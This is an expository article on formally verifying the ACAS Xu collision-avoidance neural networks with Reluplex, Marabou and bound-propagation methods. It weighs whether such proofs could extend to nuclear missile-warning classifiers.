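# Lessons from formally verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for nuclear warning classifiers

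## ACAS Xu and nuclear warning classifiers as verification problems

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) tells an unmanned aircraft when and which way to turn to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its decisions come from very large tables computed in advance. In 2016 researchers proposed replacing one of these tables with a neural network because the table did not fit into the memory of ordinary aircraft computers. A year later a Stanford University team used the networks that grew out of this proposal to demonstrate formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, instead of testing samples. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle, and they became the field's standard test case.

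A nuclear warning classifier is a learned model that labels data from sources such as radar, infrared sensors or satellite images as showing, or not showing, a missile launch or attack. A wrong label could influence a government's decision to use nuclear weapons, and testing offers little assurance because nobody has a sample of real nuclear attacks to test on, so formal proof looks attractive. Whether the ACAS Xu experience gives reason to expect such a proof depends on what made the ACAS Xu proofs possible, beginning with how the system's researchers ended up with such small networks.

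### From a decision table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with given probabilities and each outcome has a penalty. They used dynamic programming, a standard method for solving such models, to work backwards from the outcomes and compute the expected penalty of each action in each state. They stored the results in a table. In flight, the system finds the entry nearest to the current situation and issues the action with the lowest expected penalty as an advisory.

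*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven inputs for the table that governs horizontal manoeuvres. The ranges below apply to the networks verified in that paper.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
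| v_own | own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

One of the five advisories, "clear of conflict," lets the aircraft keep its course. The other four are weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. The inputs include the previous advisory so that successive advisories stay consistent.

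Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Dropping states in areas where neighbouring values hardly differ cut this by a factor of 180. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB for older machines. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 MB, which is still too little for the 2 GB table.

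*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed shrinking the table either by removing its redundancy or by training a deep neural network to approximate it. The network passes its inputs through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, with weights set during training, and then applies the function max(0, x), called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero.

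A single network with all seven inputs needed only 2.4 MB, but Julian and colleagues found that its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states. It was also fifty times slower than looking up an entry in the table, which mattered because the system may have to handle as many as 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. They therefore trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of nine τ values and five previous advisories. Only the network for the current combination has to run, and it takes the remaining five inputs.

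In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total. Its five outputs score the five possible advisories, and the network advises the one with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and offsets, so all 45 networks have about 600,000. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 MB, consistent with the paper's figure of less than 3 MB.

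Julian and colleagues split the task among 45 small networks to match the running time of the table. The small size later helped the verifiers, but that was a by-product. Designers of a system with different constraints would not have this reason to build 45 tiny networks.

Replacing the table with a network also made the system harder to check. A program can go through every entry in a table, but a network accepts any combination of five real numbers, including the infinitely many that lie between the table's grid points. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues argued that no such testing could rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

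### The standard uses tables

The networks in all this work are an early prototype, as Katz and colleagues note, and differ from the standardised ACAS Xu. EUROCAE, the European body for avionics standards, and RTCA, its American counterpart, published their standards for the system in December 2020. The scope text of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) mentions "the process of optimizing the lookup tables", which implies that the standard relies on tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the system depends on large certified tables, which encode the exact decision logic used in operation.

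The evidence from ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, is similar. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, reports that the table version had flown in tests, while the network version was still a plan. The famous proofs therefore concern a research substitute for one part of ACAS Xu, and they do not show that anyone has certified a neural network for collision avoidance by formal proof.

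How well the networks replace the tables depends on the measure used. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' final set of networks let aircraft come dangerously close at a rate of 1.451 per 10,000, slightly better than the 1.472 of the table it imitated. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the prototype networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's answer was clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. Part of that gap may arise because the two groups seem to have used different editions of the tables, since the grid in the 2026 comparison has roughly 450 million states in total, against 120 million in the 2018 work. Even so, the networks can evidently perform well on average in simulation while often disagreeing with the tables in states where a turn is due.

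In response, recent work preserves the table's decisions exactly. Boniol and colleagues drop the network and compress the table without loss. Christensen and colleagues keep a network but store the correct entry for every grid point where it errs, so the combination matches the table across the whole grid. Both methods need a complete table of correct answers.

### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

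In this field, a property is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". In the third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, the input set contains the encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and heading towards the aircraft, while the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The property requires that clear of conflict is not the best-scoring advisory for any of these encounters, so the network must command a turn.

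In this property, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the distance between them in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, the turn comes too late to help much. The property is sensible and has been proved, but it is an open-loop property, meaning that it describes a single run of the network and leaves out the flight before and after. A closed-loop property covers the network and the aircraft as they act on each other over time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found that the prototype allows collisions when analysed in a closed loop.

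A counterexample is an input in the stated set whose output breaks the property. The eighth property concerns encounters with a large vertical separation in which the previous advisory was weak left. The network should output either clear of conflict or weak left again. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, found an input for which the network did neither, and its output there also differed from the table's. A counterexample is more useful to engineers than a failure to prove the property, because they can run it through the network, look at what went wrong and retrain.

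A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. If a sound verifier reports that the third property holds, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" for any head-on encounter in the set that the property covers. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound, but their program calculates with rounded numbers to save time, and they acknowledge that this forfeits the strict guarantee.

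A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, but the time needed can be impractical. Reluplex is complete, yet it ran out of time on the seventh property, which requires that one network never command a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The input set for this property covers nearly the entire range of the five inputs.

A network is locally robust at a chosen input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of it. Researchers usually write this distance as δ and measure it as the largest change in any one input variable. At one of five arbitrarily chosen points, Katz and colleagues found an input within δ = 0.05 that changes the advisory, and proved that no input within 0.025 does.

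Local robustness is easy to state for any classifier, including image classifiers, because it doesn't require a description of the right answer. For the same reason, a network can be locally robust and still give the wrong answer. Local robustness is also not desirable everywhere. Irfan and colleagues point out that it cannot be expected to hold near a decision boundary, where the answer has to change, for example from "turn" to "keep your course".

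A specification is the full set of properties that define correct behaviour. Katz and colleagues' ten properties are far from a complete specification. The closest thing to a specification for the ACAS Xu networks is the table, which Christensen and colleagues treat as one.

### The nuclear warning chain

Much less is public about nuclear warning than about ACAS Xu. The sensors are the best-documented part. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a missile soon after launch from the intense heat its engines give off during the few minutes they burn. The United States is replacing its satellites for this purpose. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October that the US Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites.

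A constellation called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared is meant to replace the Space-Based Infrared System, according to *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*, from the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz. Three satellites would cover the middle latitudes and two would cover the far north. The Space Force has requested no money for the northern pair in fiscal 2027 because it expects satellites in low and medium orbits to cover the pole, but a House committee wants to keep the programme going.

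The ground segment is also changing. Taylor (2026), in *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied*, reports that a company announced a $446.8 million agreement to build ground infrastructure for the medium-orbit satellites and link older and newer ground systems into one network.

A proof about a classifier holds for a set of inputs, which engineers define in terms of what particular sensors deliver. When the sensors change, engineers have to redefine that set and probably retrain the classifier.

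The rest of the chain is well known in outline. Large ground radars detect the missiles later, once they climb above the radar's horizon. Software turns raw satellite and radar readings into detections and joins these into tracks, which estimate each object's position, velocity and other features over time. Warning centres compare the satellite and radar data because heat sensing and radar rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to produce a false signal in both. Officers then judge whether the data indicate an attack, and commanders receive that assessment. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so all of this happens in minutes.

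A learned classifier could sit at several points in the warning chain. The examples here are inferred from how such chains generally work and do not describe any known system. Near the sensor, a classifier could take a patch of an infrared image and label it as a missile plume or as something else, such as sunlight on a cloud. Even a patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs. After tracking, it could take perhaps a dozen numbers that describe one object's motion and brightness. At the end of the chain, it could take all current tracks and label the whole situation as an attack or not.

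ACAS Xu has the same layered structure. EUROCAE describes one module that detects and tracks nearby aircraft and another that identifies threats and issues guidance. The verified networks imitate part of the second module. They have few inputs because the tracking module reduces the sensor data to a handful of numbers, which the proofs take as given. A warning classifier that works on tracks would be in a comparable position, but one that works on images would be performing a task that the ACAS Xu proofs don't cover.

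There is little public evidence on whether nuclear warning systems use machine learning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon is seeking artificial intelligence to cut through the confusion of missile defence. Missile defence is closely related to nuclear warning, but a defence system has to work out which object to shoot at, whereas a warning system has to establish whether an attack is under way. The two can use the same sensors and tracks, so a tool built for one could plausibly be adapted for the other. However, a search for tools does not show that a learned model labels data in the warning chain today, and the Space Force programmes above establish which sensors will feed the chain but not whether such a model is used. For now, any claim about the inputs, size or error rate of a real nuclear warning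 classifier is an inference from civilian or other military systems.

### False alarms and missed launches

A nuclear warning classifier can raise a false alarm, reporting a launch that has not happened, or miss a launch that has. Both superpowers' warning systems produced false alarms during the Cold War, without any machine learning. Classifiers usually compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

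Almost every scene a nuclear warning classifier processes contains no attack, so even tiny error rates matter. A hypothetical classifier that labels one scene per second and wrongly reports a launch once in a million scenes would produce a false alarm about every twelve days. Showing by sampling that the rate is far lower takes an enormous number of samples, which must resemble the conditions in which an error would matter most.

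Ruling out false alarms means proving that the output is "no launch" for every input in a set of no-launch scenes, and ruling out missed launches means proving that it is "launch" for every input in a set of launch scenes. Neither proof is enough alone, since a program that always answers "no launch" has the first property. ACAS Xu has the same two kinds of property. Katz and colleagues' tenth property requires one network to answer "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away in a certain range of positions, which guards against needless alerts, and their third guards against missed alerts. They could write down both input sets in a line or two, as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but it is far from obvious how to write down the set of all infrared images that show a missile launch.

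### The argument in three premises

The case for drawing lessons from ACAS Xu, or for refusing to, can be put as follows.

1. The ACAS Xu proofs succeeded because three conditions held: the networks had few inputs, the networks were small, and there was a clear specification to check them against.
2. A proof of similar strength for a nuclear warning classifier needs the same three conditions, or something that can take the place of whichever is missing.
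3. Whether a warning classifier can meet a condition, or find a substitute for it, is a separate question for each of the three.

The first premise is a claim about causes, and it is plausible but open to dispute. On size, Katz and colleagues showed that a naive search may have to consider two cases for every ReLU, or 2^300 combinations for 300 ReLUs. On inputs, Bak and Tran note that the alternative of rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network on every grid point works only when there are few inputs. The specification is the weakest of the three proposed causes. Katz and colleagues' second property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested it on, and they then concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable after all. Even with a complete table of answers, they had written a property they later decided they did not need, so the specification was less clear than the premise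 implies.

In the second premise, "similar strength" means a proof that the network's answers are correct across a whole region of inputs. Proofs of local robustness around sample images would not qualify, however many images they covered. The premise must also allow for substitutes because verification methods have improved considerably since 2017, and a large network is not necessarily as hard to verify now as it was then.

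The third premise matters because a classifier can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. A classifier that works on tracks might have a dozen inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, but its designers might still have no agreed statement of which tracks amount to an attack.

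## Exhaustive search with the Reluplex solver

Katz and colleagues prove a property by searching for an input that breaks it. Their program, Reluplex, takes the equations that define the network, the set of inputs that the property covers, and the condition that the output violates the property. If some values satisfy all three, Reluplex returns them as a counterexample. If no values can, the property holds for every input in the set. Reluplex can cover the whole set at once because it works on the equations.

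### Networks as constraints

Apart from its ReLUs, an ACAS Xu network is linear, so Katz and colleagues write each unit's weighted sum as an equation. They give every ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and require that f = max(0, b). A network with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs then has 610 variables, 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU constraints.

The property adds a few inequalities that state the input ranges and the negation of the requirement. The third property rules out the advisory "clear of conflict" in close head-on encounters, so its negation is that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory.

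An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The general-purpose SMT solvers of 2017 had no direct support for ReLUs, so a user had to encode each one as a choice between two cases. In the active case, the input b is at least zero and the output f equals b. In the inactive case, b is at most zero and f is zero. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to check.

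A network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network. A solver may not have to check them all, since a single contradiction can eliminate many combinations, but Katz and colleagues report that the exponential growth also occurs in practice. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

### Repair first, split later

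Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable, starting at zero. It treats some variables as free and computes the others from them, so the equations always hold, but some values may fall outside their permitted ranges. If a free variable is out of range, simplex moves it back. If a computed variable is out of range, simplex rearranges the equations to swap it with a free one that still has room to move, and then adjusts the out-of-range variable.

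Each correction can push other variables out of range, so simplex repeats the process until it finds a solution or proves that none exists. The trial values are a solution once every variable is in range. There is no solution if a computed variable is still too low when every free variable in its equation is already at the limit that raises it most, or still too high when each is at the limit that lowers it most. The equation is then the proof, because no permitted values of its free variables can give the computed variable a permitted value.

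Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance for temporary errors to the ReLUs. In Reluplex, the two variables of a ReLU may be inconsistent, for example with b at 0 and f at 0.5. Reluplex first brings all variables into range, then picks a ReLU whose variables are inconsistent and repairs it by changing b or f. If the repair pushes another variable out of range, the simplex steps correct it. If all ranges, equations and ReLU constraints eventually hold together, Reluplex has found a counterexample without having to choose cases.

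Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the ReLU into its two cases when the count reaches five, a threshold the team found by experiment. To prove the property, it must then show that neither case contains a counterexample. No branch of the search can split the same ReLU twice, so the search always ends, but in the worst case it has to examine 2^n combinations of cases for n ReLUs. Kuper, Katz and colleagues describe this approach as lazy in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), because it puts off choices that may turn out not to matter.

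Many ReLUs never need a split because the bounds on their variables already determine whether they are active or inactive. For example, if b = 2p − q, with p between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, then b lies between 1 and 4. The ReLU must be active, so Reluplex can replace it with the linear equation f = b. A split narrows the range of one variable, which narrows the ranges of others, so one split can determine the state of several more ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the state of all the rest.

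Reluplex also uses bounds to detect when a branch contains no solution, which happens when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. It then goes back to an earlier split, sometimes undoing several at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three immediately, because changing them would not remove the contradiction.

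### A network with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. With the weights in their equations, the network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

They describe the output as always identical to the input x, but that is true only when x is zero or positive. For negative x the output is −x, so the network computes the absolute value |x|. The error doesn't affect their example, where the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

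The linear equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The table below shows the steps of the search, omitting the rearrangements of the equations.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
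| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is yes: the input 0.5 gives the output 0.5. Reluplex needed one ReLU repair and no split.

Showing that a query is impossible takes more work. For example, the query might be whether y can be 1.5 or more when x is between −1 and 1. It can't, because |x| is at most 1, but simple bounds are not enough to prove this. They place b₁ and b₂ between −1 and 1, and therefore f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1, which would allow y to be as high as 2.

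Repairing one ReLU at a time doesn't determine whether a solution exists either. Suppose the search has reached y = 1.5 with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5. Repairing the first ReLU by raising b₁ to 1 forces x to 1 and b₂ to −1, which contradicts f₂ = 0.5. Repairing the second ReLU by raising b₂ to 0.5 forces x to −0.5, which violates the first ReLU again.

A split on the first ReLU ends the search:

- If the first ReLU is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then b₂ is at most zero, so f₂ = 0 and y = f₁ = x, which is at most 1.
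- If the first ReLU is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0 and f₁ = 0. Then y = f₂ = −x, which is again at most 1.

Both cases contradict the requirement that y be at least 1.5, which proves that the output stays below 1.5 for every input between −1 and 1. A naive search would have considered four combinations of ReLU states, but here the bounds determined the second ReLU's state as soon as the search fixed the first.

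### The worst case

The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into a question about a network. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

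Katz and colleagues prove the result by translating 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with three clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂), (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂), (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

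The corresponding network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of building block:

- "Not" is 1 − x.
- "Or" is 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 0 if all three values are 0 and exactly 1 if one or more of them are 1.
- "And" is the sum of the clause values, which reaches 3 only if all three clauses are true.

The output can therefore be 3 exactly when the formula has a solution. One solution sets X₁ and X₃ to true and the other variables to false. A verifier that could solve every such problem quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

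The construction needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts everything in between. Katz and colleagues added a further block that was meant to exclude the values in between, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets them through, including the input ½. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. This is the two-ReLU network from the previous example, shifted by a half in each direction.

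Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the part of the proof about checking a solution. The original argument uses an input as the proposed solution, but doesn't show that a suitable input always has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Given such a list, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can check these quickly. With both repairs, the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs cannot exceed a fixed limit.

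This worst-case result describes how verification time grows across an unlimited family of networks. It gives good reason to doubt that any verifier will be fast on all of them, but it doesn't determine how long it takes to verify a particular network with 300 ReLUs. The networks used to prove the result encode logical puzzles, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to resemble them. They also have one input for every variable in the puzzle, so the result doesn't show how hard verification is for networks with only five inputs.

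By the same reasoning, verifying one network is weak evidence that another of the same size can be verified. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same layout, yet Reluplex proved the first property on 41 of them and ran out of time on the other four.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, using two of the networks. Each query tested whether an output could reach a given value, and in each case it could. The solvers had four hours per query.

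| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The first four are general SMT solvers. The team attributed these solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that also uses rounded arithmetic, was fast whenever it could avoid choosing between cases and timed out otherwise.

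The comparison is small, and since every query had a solution, it measured how fast the solvers find examples and didn't test their ability to prove that none exists. It was also somewhat unfavourable to Gurobi, because the encoding described each ReLU with "a very large positive constant", and tighter limits for each ReLU would have made the problem easier. Integer programming, the technique Gurobi used here, is still used with such limits for small networks, according to the tool descriptions in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

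The main experiment covered ten properties. The number of networks varies by property because Katz and colleagues chose the networks for each one as part of its definition.

| No. | Requirement | Networks | Verdict | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | proven on 41, timeout on 4 | 394,517 for the 41 proofs |
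| 2 | In the same encounters, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proven on 1, violated on 35 | 463 for the proof, 82,419 for the violations |
| 3 | If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the network does not advise clear of conflict | 42 | proven on all | 28,156 |
| 4 | If the intruder is close ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the own aircraft, the network does not advise clear of conflict | 42 | proven on all | 12,475 |
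| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises strong right | 1 | proven | 19,355 |
| 6 | If the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and not roughly ahead, the network advises clear of conflict | 1 | proven | 180,288 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network advises clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 40,102 |
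| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network advises strong left even after a previous weak right | 1 | proven | 99,634 |
| 10 | If the intruder is at least 36,000 feet away in a certain range of directions, the network advises clear of conflict | 1 | proven | 19,944 |

Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples for the 171 combinations of property and network, and timed out on the other five. The listed times add up to about ten days. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 but planned to retrain the network that violated property 8, so they couldn't tell from the verdicts alone which networks were at fault.

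Reluplex took about five minutes per network on property 4 and about eleven on property 3, but 50 hours on a single network for property 6. The size of the input set probably explains much of the difference. Property 3 covers a narrow range of distances and directions, so the bounds are tight from the start. Property 6 allows almost any distance beyond 12,000 feet, most directions and all speeds. Size can't explain all of the difference, though, because property 5 also covers a fairly small set but took more than five hours.

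Reluplex stayed far from the worst case and could leave most of the 300 ReLUs in a network unsplit. The longest chain of nested splits averaged 47 for property 1 and 22 for property 3, and reached 69 for property 8. Summed over all the networks, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for property 1 and about 52,000 for property 3.

Properties 3 and 4 held on every network tested partly because of how the team defined them. The definitions exclude the three networks used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and loss of vertical separation is 60, 80 or 100 seconds away. A later tool paper, *NNV* (2020), reports testing both properties on all 45 networks, with 42 proofs and three violations for each. Given the 42 earlier proofs, the violations must come from the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. The omission is reasonable, since an aircraft has little need to turn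 at once if the intruder will not reach its altitude for at least a minute. Still, somebody had to know when each property should apply before the proofs could succeed.

### Tests of robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five arbitrary points, for five values of the distance δ: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At three of the points, Reluplex proved robustness for every δ. At the other two, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05.

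These tests show more clearly how solving time depends on the size of the input set, because the network and the point stay the same while δ changes. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. Increasing δ tenfold made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long, while the volume of the five-dimensional input set grew 100,000 times larger. Finding a counterexample could be much faster. At the first point, Reluplex found one for each of the three largest values of δ in four minutes or less.

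Five small neighbourhoods cover only a tiny part of the input space, so Katz and colleagues also considered global robustness, which covers all inputs. To check it, Reluplex has to analyse two copies of the network whose inputs differ by at most δ. The property requires that each pair of corresponding outputs differ by at most some ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs, to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, and removes the restriction to a small region. They proved this property only for small networks and left larger ones for future work.

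Global robustness cannot simply require any two similar inputs to receive the same label, because similar inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary receive different labels. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) therefore checks regions of the input space, rather than single points or the whole space. It groups inputs whose correct labels are known into clusters that share one label, then uses Reluplex to check whether the network assigns a particular wrong label anywhere in a cluster's region.

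On an ACAS Xu network and a network for handwritten digits, it found some regions free of all wrong labels and others free of only certain wrong labels. This extends the proofs beyond single points but requires many inputs with known labels. Designers of ACAS Xu can generate as many as they like from the table. For a nuclear warning classifier, the inputs in the clusters labelled "launch" would have to come from tests, space launches or simulations.

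### Marabou and later solvers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the program has changed since then. Marabou still searches for values that satisfy linear and ReLU constraints and splits ReLUs when necessary, but by default it no longer repairs them one at a time. Instead, a procedure called DeepSoI adds up the violations of all ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou also recomputes bounds layer by layer each time the search reaches a new branch.

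Marabou can divide a query among several processors by splitting ReLUs or by splitting the input ranges. By default it splits the input ranges only if the network has ten inputs or fewer. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs, meet this limit, and a classifier that uses a short list of track features might too, but one that takes even a small infrared image would have far too many inputs.

Marabou can also produce certificates for its proofs. For every branch it rules out, it records the combination of equations that the bounds contradict, so that a separate, simpler program can check the result. Such checks are useful because the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex left some doubt about its verdicts. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, covering more than 1.46 million branches. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of these branches, and a trusted SMT solver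 confirmed the rest. These certificates are stronger evidence than the 2017 results, but they cover less than two thirds of the queries.

Images are harder for this family of solvers. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied Reluplex to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's first layers condense the image into a set of features, and Reluplex checks only the later layers. It can prove that small changes to the features leave the label unchanged, but this doesn't establish which changes to the pixels are harmless. In a warning classifier that reads images, noise, glare or deliberate interference would enter through the pixels.

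SMT-based tools remain competitive, though they no longer lead the field. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second in the 2023 edition of an annual competition for neural network verifiers, and was the best of those that ran without a graphics processor. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it as a participant in eleven sets of queries, including ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues do not include it among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, so there is no evidence from that year of how it would have performed.

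The highest-placed tool with a classic SMT design in 2026 was NeuralSAT, in fourth place. It searches over the cases of the ReLUs and uses each contradiction it finds to avoid repeating it elsewhere in the search. It tests whether a set of cases is possible using approximate bounds on the network's values. The competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 queries and a combined time limit of six hours, whereas Reluplex had needed ten days for a similar number. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the network's outputs directly and splits the problem only when those bounds are too loose to decide the property.

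## Proof by bounding the network's outputs

Bound propagation can prove a property without searching for a counterexample. A verifier starts with the ranges of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values must stay within for any input in those ranges. If every output within the final limits satisfies the property, the property holds. The simplest form takes little more computation than running the network a few times, but the limits are usually wider than the range of values the network produces.

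A loose limit can prevent a proof, but if the arithmetic is exact, it cannot produce a false one. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1.5, and the output's true maximum is 1. A computed upper limit of 1.2 proves the property, while a limit of 2 neither proves nor disproves it. If the true maximum were 1.6, the property would be false, and no valid upper limit could prove it, because every one would be 1.6 or more. Rounding can produce an upper limit slightly below the true maximum. To prevent this, some verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up at every step.

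### Intervals and lost dependencies

The simplest limits are intervals. The verifier finds the upper limit of a weighted sum by taking the upper end of the range for each value with a positive weight and the lower end for each value with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower limit. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

The network in the Reluplex example computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x lies between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. It bounds each ReLU separately and adds the two maximums, although the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x = −1.

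*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem. Its verifier, ReluVal, reduces the problem by keeping a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. The paper illustrates this with a toy steering network that takes a distance d between 4 and 6 and an angle a between 1 and 5. The network's two hidden units compute 2d + 3a and d + a, and its output is the first minus the second. The property requires that the output never exceed 20.

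| Method | Output range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0 to 22 | undecided |
| Plain intervals, after halving the range of a | 2 to 20 | proven |
| Symbolic intervals | 6 to 16 | proven |

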